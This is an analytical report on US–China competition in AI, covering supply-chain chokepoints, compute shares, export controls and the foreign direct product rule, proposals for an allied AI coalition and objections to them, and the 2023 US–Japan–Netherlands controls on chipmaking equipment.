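# Alliances and Partnerships in AI Competition: The United States, China and the Case for Coalition-Building

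## Which countries control the parts of AI

The United States and China are competing to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and supply it to the rest of the world. Neither makes everything AI needs. An AI model runs on specialised chips in data centres. A Taiwanese company makes most of those chips with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the machine builders need metals that come mainly from Chinese refineries. Both governments therefore try to win the cooperation of other states. Some are allies, which have promised by treaty to help defend each other. Others are partners, which cooperate on particular matters without a defence commitment. Whether these ties make a country stronger in AI depends first on what the other states can offer.

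These inputs are usually described as the AI stack, with minerals and energy at the bottom, followed by chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres, models and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements. It records both what each country's firms supply and what takes place on its soil, which can differ a great deal. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the chain while Switzerland hosts one, and Vietnamese firms hold one while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself, and this applies to every share below. The shares count firms by their home country, except for computing power in data centres, which is counted by location.

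### The layers of the AI stack

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in polishing compounds for chips and in the magnets and lasers of chipmaking machines. China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that semiconductor manufacturing requires, Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. The ores are less rare than the name suggests, and other countries mine them too. China's control is strongest in refining, the chemical separation of metals that occur mixed together, which is a polluting process with low profit margins. Ruberry also reports that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China. This overall share is a poor measure of dependence, since the lack of one cheap material can stop a factory. An input with few suppliers and no ready substitute is a chokepoint, because whoever controls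 it can deny it to others. Beijing put export controls on rare earths in 2025.

China also has the advantage in energy. It generates about a third of the world's electricity, more than twice as much as the United States. Electricity is not sent across oceans, however, so an ally's surplus helps only if someone builds data centres in that country.

The next layer up is chipmaking equipment, the best known of which is the lithography machine. It prints the outline of a circuit by projecting patterned light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A chip factory repeats this dozens of times to build up a processor layer by layer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best versions. Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres, which prints much finer lines in one pass. A factory with only DUV machines can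 approach the same fineness by exposing a layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and spoils more chips, so the factory makes fewer advanced AI chips at a higher cost.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines. It also leads in DUV, where its rivals are Nikon and Canon of Japan. ASML's machines include parts made outside the Netherlands. The German firm Zeiss makes the optics, and an ASML subsidiary makes light sources in San Diego, a location that matters for American law.

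Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch them away and inspect the result. The leading makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Around 2020, American firms had roughly two-fifths of the world market for all chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms a little under a third and Dutch firms a little under a fifth. Chinese toolmakers have grown since then, mostly through domestic sales, so the three countries' combined share, then about nine-tenths, is probably somewhat lower now.

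Chip production is the most concentrated layer. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026). No other company could replace it quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new factories take years to build. China's own chipmakers have no EUV machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is therefore limited to 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes. TSMC already uses more advanced processes.

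An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, sold roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM in 2025, and Micron of the United States sold nearly all the rest. China is very short of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American chip designer, Nvidia, has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

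American firms have a larger share of chip design than of any other hardware layer. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI), and Google's and Amazon's chips account for much of the rest. The five largest designers that Epoch AI tracks are these three, AMD (also American) and Huawei. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. On those figures, the four American firms have more than 96 per cent of the five-firm total, though this excludes smaller Chinese designers.

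The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have the strongest models. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs led Chinese ones by six to nine months. The commercial gap is wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. The best ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and are some months behind the best American models. Market shares are hard to establish, since no one can count every copy that users run on their own machines. Open-weight models appeal to governments that fear dependence, because an American company can end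 access to a closed model, but a developer cannot take back a model that has been downloaded. Chinese chips have started to run popular models and to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, so China may in time be able to offer chips and models together, though for now it has few chips to spare.

### The compute gap

Compute allows the most direct comparison of the two countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records, a method that works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American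 share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip is little more than half as powerful as the world average.

A split of 72 to 10 between the United States and China is about seven to one, which is also Wang's ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine to one. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent, or about five to one. These estimates measure different things, and the Chinese figure in each is less certain than the American one. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because data coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

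Smuggling also makes China's total compute more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range would raise China's total by about half and still leave it far behind the United States.

The gap is also visible in individual data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that three of the world's sixty largest sites are Chinese. Huawei owns one of China's biggest, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then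 used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill them. They estimated that the site would hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Much of the difference comes from the chips. Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each have two and a half times that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

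American policy creates part of this gap and could shrink it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Allies hold little compute of their own. The United States and China account for 82 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022, leaving 18 per cent for every other country. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the AI clusters in Epoch AI's 2025 count. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including some located outside the United States.

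### Treaty allies and what they add

The United States has defence treaties with 36 allies: the other 31 members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand. The 1947 Rio Treaty adds much of Latin America, at least on paper, and brings the total above fifty. China has one treaty ally, North Korea, under a 1961 pact. Instead of forming more alliances, China maintains more than a hundred ranked "partnerships", which carry no duty to fight.

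The United States built most of its alliance network in the 1940s and 1950s to contain the Soviet Union and its allies, so the network's fit with the AI supply chain is uneven and partly luck. In *Legacy or Liability?*, Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assessed how useful seven allies are against China. They judged Japan, South Korea and Germany key to semiconductor supply chains, and Australia, Japan and South Korea key to critical minerals. They considered the Philippines militarily useful for its geography but thought it had little else to contribute. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They left out Taiwan and India because the United States has no treaty commitment to defend either, but Taiwan's omission is a major limitation when applying their assessment to AI.

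The table adds the shares of the treaty allies to the American share at each layer. Taiwan, as a partner, stands outside the sum.

| Layer | United States | United States and treaty allies | Largest holder outside that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths for chipmaking (2026) | Under 10% | About 10% at most | China, some 90% |
| EUV lithography machines (2026) | None | All (Netherlands) | None |
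| All chipmaking equipment (about 2020) | About 40% | About 90% | China, small but growing |
| Production of leading AI chips (2026) | Very small | Very small | Taiwan, almost all |
| High-bandwidth memory (2025) | About 20% | Nearly all | China, at an early stage |
| AI chip design, five largest firms (2026) | Over 96% | Over 96% | China, under 4% |
| AI compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | Between 72% and 90% | China, about 10% |
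| Leading closed models (2026) | Nearly all | Nearly all | China, some months behind |
| Leading open-weight models (2026) | Few | Few | China, most |

Allies make the largest difference in equipment and memory. Without the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, the United States would have no lithography machines to withhold and only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Allies add almost nothing in chip design and models, because the American share is already close to the whole. They have so far been unable to fill the gap in rare earths. The most important supplier to American AI companies is in Taiwan, and US law commits the United States only to providing Taiwan with arms.

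China's position is weaker on balance, though it is far from helpless. Epoch AI modelled how a Taiwan crisis and a break in US-China trade would affect chip supplies, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States.

### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

Governments that want to use their country's share of the AI stack as leverage usually impose export controls, which legally require a licence to sell or transfer a technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists the goods, destinations and, in some cases, individual buyers that require a licence. The bureau can approve an exporter's application, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

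The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it can license some sales (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*; Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*). According to Epoch AI, applicants for a license to sell the H200 to China have to show that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.

An ordinary export control covers only what leaves the country that imposes it. If other supplier countries don't have matching rules, the control is unilateral, and foreign competitors can take the sales that the country's own firms have to give up, which is called backfilling. The United States addresses this with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, even if the goods never pass through the United States.

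Suppose a company in Singapore builds a machine for etching chips. The machine contains no American parts, but the factory that makes it depends on American software and production equipment. Under the rule, the machine can count as a "direct product" of American technology. If the rule also lists that type of machine, and the buyer is a Chinese chip plant on the American list, the company needs an American licence to ship it to China, even if Singapore's law permits the export. If the company ships it without a licence, the American government can fine the company or cut it off from American parts and software.

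The threat is serious because few chip or equipment factories can do without American technology. Even ASML's Dutch machines are exposed to American rules because their light sources come from San Diego. But each use of the rule gives foreign firms a reason to remove American technology from their production lines. Friendly governments may also resent Washington regulating companies on their soil. Alternatively, the other supplier countries could adopt matching controls, but Washington needs their consent for that.

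## The argument for an AI coalition and the objections to it

Since 2020, American researchers, officials and company heads have proposed winning that consent through a coalition, a group of allies and partners that act together for a stated purpose. Their plans differ over what members should pool, whom they should exclude and what they should get in return.

### Proposals from 2020 to 2026

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) is an early and detailed plan from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology. It lists ten projects and matches each with a different set of countries. To choose them, Imbrie and colleagues scored 38 countries and jurisdictions on what they could contribute and how well their interests fitted American ones. All 38 had a security agreement with the United States and either had or planned a national AI strategy. For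 controls meant to keep China dependent on imported AI chips, the best partners were Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands. For pooling government data, such as weather records and video from self-driving cars, the best were Britain, Germany, Japan, France, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Members would also coordinate their research funding and their screening of Chinese investment. In return they would get shared data and joint research, and the plan suggests visa waivers for countries that accept common rules against industrial espionage.

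Imbrie and colleagues also surveyed allied governments. Fifteen officials from 11 countries and the European Union replied. Twelve said their governments considered the United States a reliable partner on AI; the other three represented the EU, Germany and France. Several officials named industrial competition as an obstacle to working with Washington, and others cited weak American privacy rules or the American desire to "win" against China. The sample is small, and the officials replied years before the American tariffs of 2025.

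Later in 2020, Jared Cohen of Google and Richard Fontaine of CNAS proposed a "T-12" of "techno-democracies" in *Foreign Affairs*. The twelve would share information and coordinate their policies on supply chains and technical standards. The list included India, Israel, Finland and Sweden, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, two of the most important countries for making advanced chips. The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended a similar coalition in its final report of March 2021. It also called for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to align their export licensing and normally deny licenses to sell advanced lithography machines to China.

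As AI improved, the proposals became more ambitious. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a coalition whose members would hold their most capable AI systems to common safety standards, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and deny chips, and possibly cloud computing, to states that might undercut the first two commitments. Poorer members could choose from subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe expected the arrangement to start out resembling COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

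Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put forward the best-known version of the argument in an October 2024 essay, calling the strategy an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, gives more detail on the terms. Members would trade chips and equipment freely among themselves, coordinate safety rules and drug approvals, and reject the use of AI for repression. They would also defend each other with AI, which would make the coalition close to an alliance. Democracies would join first, and other states could follow if they met the standards. Amodei has a commercial interest in the proposal, since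 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would sell to the coalition's members.

The think tank RAND has argued for partnering with individual countries. Its *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) lists what Japan can contribute: inputs to the AI supply chain, advanced AI of its own, a large market that it can open or close, influence over standards, and ties to third countries that the United States may lack.

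### What a coalition could add

The main purpose of most of these plans is to control chokepoints jointly, so that when one member bars its firms from selling an input to China, another member's firms don't supply it instead. China would then have to do without the input or make its own. The trade in chipmaking equipment, discussed later, shows how much of this backfilling happens.

A coalition also gives AI companies more customers and investors. Training a leading model costs the same whether a thousand firms use it or a million, so a larger market spreads the cost over more customers. Members can close that market to rivals. In *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, Harold (2025) recommends that the United States and South Korea block Chinese AI firms from operating on their territory. This would deny Chinese developers revenue, but South Korean customers would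 lose access to some cheap and capable services.

Partners can also supply sites and electricity for data centres. CNAS (2025) recommended further data centre projects with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to prevent either from overtaking the United States in compute. The safeguards are needed because a data centre abroad strengthens a coalition only while the host government remains on its side.

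The last benefit is greater influence over standards. When many countries adopt the same technical rules and safety tests, companies elsewhere have a reason to follow them. Members together also have more votes and experts in international bodies than any one of them has alone. In the CSET survey, officials agreed more widely on common norms and standards than on any other kind of coordination.

### The arithmetic of leverage

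Economists can roughly estimate the first of these benefits. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives a formula for what a buyer loses when a group of foreign suppliers stops selling it an input. The loss depends on *s*, the group's share of the buyer's spending on the input, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. If σ is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, the buyer reduces its relative purchases from that supplier by about 3 per cent.

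The formula comes from a standard way of averaging prices. Call the buyer's cost for one unit of the combined input *P*. Then

P^(1−σ) = the sum, over all suppliers, of a × p^(1−σ)

where *p* is a supplier's price and *a* is a weight for how useful its product is. Each supplier's term, as a fraction of the sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share *s* withdraw, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) times its former size, and the buyer's cost rises by a factor of

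(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

With σ = 3, losing half the supply multiplies the cost by 1.41, and losing 90 per cent multiplies it by 3.16. These figures are illustrative because σ is very hard to estimate, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Share of supply withheld | Cost multiplier, σ = 2 | Cost multiplier, σ = 3 | Cost multiplier, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
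| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 100.00 | 10.00 | 2.51 |

A coalition's leverage grows faster as its share of supply rises, which is the strongest argument for forming one. With σ = 3, going from nothing to half the supply adds 0.41 to the multiplier on the buyer's costs, while going from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.92. Suppose a Chinese buyer's spending on chipmaking equipment matched the market shares of around 2020, when the United States held 40 per cent and the United States and its allies together held 90 per cent. The United States alone could raise the buyer's costs by 29 per cent, and the whole group could more than triple them. If Japan then left with its share of about 30 per cent, the multiplier would fall by half, from 3.16 to 1.58.

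The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices and that the buyer has time to adjust. It also treats all equipment as one product, although a factory can't use an etching machine in place of a lithography machine. For an input with a single supplier, such as EUV machines, *s* is 1 and the formula has no finite answer, which means the buyer can't get it at any price.

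Clayton and colleagues used a fuller version, which allows for domestic production, to estimate the damage from cutting off all trade in goods and services. On 2019 data, the United States acting alone could reduce Chinese producers' profits by 0.62 per cent. A coalition with the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other friendly economies could reduce them by 4.22 per cent. China alone could reduce American producers' profits by 1.05 per cent, and adding Russia, Belarus, Iran and Syria raises this only to 1.11 per cent. By these estimates, the United States has less leverage than China when each acts alone, but much more when friendly economies join it. The estimates cover the whole economy, though, and Clayton and colleagues warn that such broad categories can hide China's control of particular inputs such as rare earths.

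### How coercion drives countries away

This kind of leverage has a drawback. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained where it comes from, using the term "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same hub. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use for international payments, which the United States has used to track terrorist finance and isolate Iran.

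Clayton and colleagues ask how other countries respond when they expect this. In their model, every government first decides how far to subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict foreign inputs. Then the dominant power, or hegemon, makes its demands, and anyone who refuses loses access to its inputs. The most it can demand is the difference between what the other side earns with access and without it. A government that expects such demands will therefore build up alternatives beforehand, even inefficient ones, so that it would lose less by refusing.

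In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely, and all end up poorer than if nobody had used coercion. The hegemon can do better by committing in advance to ask for less. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, more of them stay in its network, and it gets more from them in total.

The model applies to a coalition's members as well as its targets. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that Amodei published the June essay one day before Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. Episodes like this strengthen the case for AI sovereignty, a state's ability to use and govern AI without needing another state's permission.

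Partial independence may be enough to protect a country from a dominant supplier. The curve is steep where one supplier dominates, so a country that moves a small part of its purchases elsewhere gains a lot of protection. Clayton and colleagues calculate that a rival with 10 per cent of the market can free a small or medium-sized economy from much of the pressure, without gaining much power over it. If that holds for AI, Chinese chips and models could weaken American leverage over third countries long before they matched American ones in quality or sales.

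### Free-riding, slow decisions and leaks

A coalition also has to get its members to do their part. If Japan and the Netherlands stop selling a machine to China, South Korea gets whatever security this brings even if its own firms keep selling and earn more than before. COCOM had this problem in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

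O'Keefe would give the benefits only to countries that kept the rules, with inspectors and fellow members checking compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. This is a serious threat to a country that only buys them, but a much weaker one to a country that makes something the others need. If the coalition expelled the Netherlands, for example, it would lose access to Dutch lithography machines.

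A coalition can also be slow to decide. COCOM required unanimity, so one reluctant member could hold up a change, and AI hardware changes faster than most of the goods on COCOM's lists did. Imbrie and colleagues accept that working with allies brings inefficiency and compromise. They propose forming a small group for each task, and only three governments are key to lithography. Small groups are less useful for safety rules or common standards, whose value comes from wide adoption.

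Sharing technology also creates more places where it can leak. Just over half of the officials in the CSET survey said their governments worried about foreigners studying or working in fields with military uses, but a third didn't know whether theirs did. Harold wants South Korea and the United States to tighten security at universities and AI laboratories. O'Keefe worries that a member could accept chips and model weights, then leave the coalition and keep them.

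Members could instead use models that run in someone else's data centre. They would then have no copy of the model that could be stolen or that they could keep, but they would depend on the host's goodwill. Keeping control in American hands would help protect the coalition's secrets, while sharing some of it would reassure members, and it is hard to see how a coalition could do much of both.

### What seven allies would contribute against China

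Allies also have their own interests in China. The Carnegie study by Chivvis and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to weigh these against what the allies can offer. They read the strategy documents of the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations and identified eight goals that Washington expects allies to support. Four concern the economy and technology: keeping advanced technology from China, limiting investment in sensitive Chinese industries, finding other sources of chips, and finding other sources of critical minerals. The other four are military support in Asia, joint weapons production, backing in international institutions, and influence in developing countries. For each goal, they rated each ally as very, somewhat or not important and judged how willing it was to help. They also considered entanglement, the risk that an ally draws the United States into a conflict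 in which Washington has little at stake.

Japan ranked well ahead of the other countries. It can help with all eight goals, is very important for seven, and carries a low risk of entanglement. Australia also carries a low risk but can help less, and its willingness to cooperate has varied. South Korea has valuable chip and memory industries, but it has been reluctant to oppose China, needs a large American military commitment, and could draw the United States into a war with North Korea. Britain, France and Germany can do little militarily in Asia but can help more with technology and diplomacy.

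The allies' economic interests in China are a large part of the difficulty in building a coalition. Japan was the fifth-largest foreign investor in China in 2024, Germany the eighth and France the ninth, and South Korea was seventh in 2023. Japan and South Korea are also the two allies whose cooperation matters most for keeping technology from China. According to Chivvis and colleagues, all the allies have done less than the United States to prevent technology transfers to China, partly because they fear Chinese retaliation and partly because they are less worried about the consequences. Still, Japan and the Netherlands have agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking technology, so these interests don't rule out cooperation on specific issues.

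Chivvis and colleagues conclude that the alliances remain a source of strength, but that Washington should be more cautious about deepening them. They add that each new ally increases resilience less than the one before. This is probably right for securing supplies, since a third source of gallium is worth less than a second. But when the aim is to deny supplies to China, the formula shows that the last major supplier to join may add the most. The study is therefore weaker evidence about export controls than its breadth suggests, especially as it leaves out the Netherlands. Chivvis and colleagues also measure allies only by their usefulness to American strategy, without examining whether that strategy is sound.

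### The arms race objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Amodei's first essay in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to get there first. He expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so whoever finishes first would lose control of it, with disastrous results for both sides. He therefore calls the contest a "suicide race".

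He proposes that each country set binding safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards, but could not deploy AGI until they had shown quantitatively that they could control it. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

Amodei's main answer is that losing the race would also be a disaster. He compares a country without powerful AI facing one that has it to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and he fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent. A commenter on Tegmark's essay identified the central question as whether people should fear losing control of AI more than lasting authoritarian rule.

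The two sides also disagree about the choice each government faces. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) finds that the contest could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. On Tegmark's assumptions there is no such dilemma, because winning is worthless. A government that shared those assumptions would have no reason to race even if its rival did. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely the winner is to keep control, and on what each government believes about that likelihood.

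It is less clear how much a coalition intensifies the race, since American and Chinese companies were competing hard before anyone had formed one. Denying chips to China slows its developers in the short run but gives Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. The newer proposals take some account of the danger. O'Keefe makes safety rules a condition of membership, and Amodei now wants governments to test the most powerful models and block any that pose unacceptable risks. These rules would bind only members, and China has little reason to accept them from a group whose purpose is to keep it behind. That may be why O'Keefe left open whether non-democracies could join.

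### Bargaining with one country at a time

Another objection comes from supporters of President Trump's "America First" approach, who want partners' help but see little point in a coalition. The American economy is larger than any single partner's, so the partner usually has more to lose in one-on-one negotiations. In a group, the partners can combine against American demands, and the group moves only as fast as its most reluctant member. The tariff negotiations of 2025 gave this view some support, as Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion in return for lower tariffs.

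One can hold a milder version of this view and still work with allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers for access to American chips, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland than the Biden administration had proposed. It also recommended using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states", countries that could lean towards the United States or China.

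A hegemon can also bargain with individual companies. A later paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explains why it might prefer to. A company deciding whether to give in to a foreign demand considers only its own losses, not those of the rest of its country, so it takes less to win its consent. A government demands more, but it can give orders to firms over which the hegemon has no leverage.

These methods suit some aims better than others. Washington needs only Japan's agreement to secure Japanese investment, but to stop China from buying a certain machine, it needs the agreement of every major supplier. A deal with one supplier achieves little until the others sign. The last to sign can demand large concessions, so each supplier has a reason to wait. Separate deals can add up to a common policy, but they take time.

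Pressure on partners also has the effect that Clayton and colleagues predict. *Japan and Australia are perfect partners in the world of AI*, published in an Australian policy institute's The Strategist, argues that the dominance of two AI superpowers is unhealthy for everyone else. It still calls the United States a vital partner, but cites the tariffs as a reason for Japan and Australia to work more closely together. Chivvis and colleagues also believe the tariffs have eroded allies' trust.

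A coalition could limit this damage if its rules bound the United States too. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members, which is close to the self-restraint that is beneficial in the model. Washington would have to follow these procedures even when a quick deal or a sudden ban looked more attractive, and partners would have to believe that the next president would do the same.

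## Chipmaking equipment: the deal with Japan and the Netherlands and the MATCH Act

The trade in chipmaking machines is a good test of the case for a coalition because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make nearly all the advanced ones. Washington first restricted its own companies, then persuaded the other two governments to adopt some of the same restrictions. Congress is now close to passing the MATCH Act, which would compel them to impose more.

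### The American controls and the 2023 understanding

Cooperation began with EUV machines. The first Trump administration started pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML has never delivered one there. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) treats this as the precedent for all later cooperation.

The controls of 7 October 2022 were much broader, and the Biden administration imposed them alone. American companies needed a licence to supply equipment to any Chinese factory that made processors in the 16/14-nanometre class or better, or memory chips beyond certain thresholds. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if they worked for a foreign company. Within days, American toolmakers pulled staff out of YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.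 ASML's other engineers and Tokyo Electron's continued to serve them, because the rules did not cover most machines built in the Netherlands and Japan.

On 27 January 2023, American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington. They published no text, and Japan and the Netherlands then each wrote rules under their own laws without naming China. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for some deposition tools and for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

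A side deal among three governments was the practical choice in 2023 because no larger body could have coordinated the controls. COCOM, whose 17 members could each veto another's request to sell a listed item, ended in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has more than 40 members and gives none of them a veto over another's sales. It changes its control lists only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any change. The 2023 understanding did not need Russia's consent, but it created no common list and no procedure for closing gaps.

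The Dutch rule did not cover some machines that could make advanced chips. It sorted immersion machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up each layer of a chip with the one below. ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models needed a licence, but the slightly less precise 1970i and 1980i did not. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over these two models whenever they contained any American part and were bound for an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring licences for them itself, and ASML went back to applying in The Hague instead of Washington. The American claim had led to a Dutch rule within eleven months, and the MATCH Act's sponsors hope to repeat that sequence on a larger scale.

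In December 2024, the United States added 24 types of equipment to its controls and put about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese, on its restricted list. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted 33 countries, among them Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, which Washington expected to run equivalent controls. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore got no exemption. The Netherlands added more measuring and inspection machines to its own list in April 2025. American equipment controls have had no substantive update since December 2024, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

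### What China bought while the rules were changing

Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. Even then, ASML had licences to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. Chinese companies used the delay to buy equipment, and in November 2023 China's imports of Dutch lithography machines were worth about ten times as much as a year earlier. The industry association SEMI put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, when China accounted for more than two-fifths of the world market.

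The companies' own reports show the same surge. The table gives China's approximate share of each company's sales. ASML's figures cover machines only and follow the calendar year. The other companies' financial years end in March (Tokyo Electron), June (Lam Research and KLA) or October (Applied Materials).

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |
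| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 28% | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| Applied Materials (US) | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research (US) | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA (US) | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

ASML told investors to expect China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and Lam expected less than 30 per cent. Part of the decline comes from booming demand for equipment elsewhere, because AI companies want more chips than the world's factories can make.

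In October 2025, a US House committee that investigates competition with China calculated that these five companies' sales to China came to $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Much of this equipment went to factories making older kinds of chips for cars and appliances, and the controls were never meant to stop those sales. But an immersion machine bought for such a factory can also print the layers of an AI chip, so stockpiling weakened the controls even where every sale was legal.

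Backfilling explains less of the surge than it appears to from the ASML figures. ASML's Chinese sales more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, but the increase took no sales from American companies, because none of them makes lithography machines for mass production. ASML attributed much of the rise to earlier orders that it had lacked the capacity to fill.

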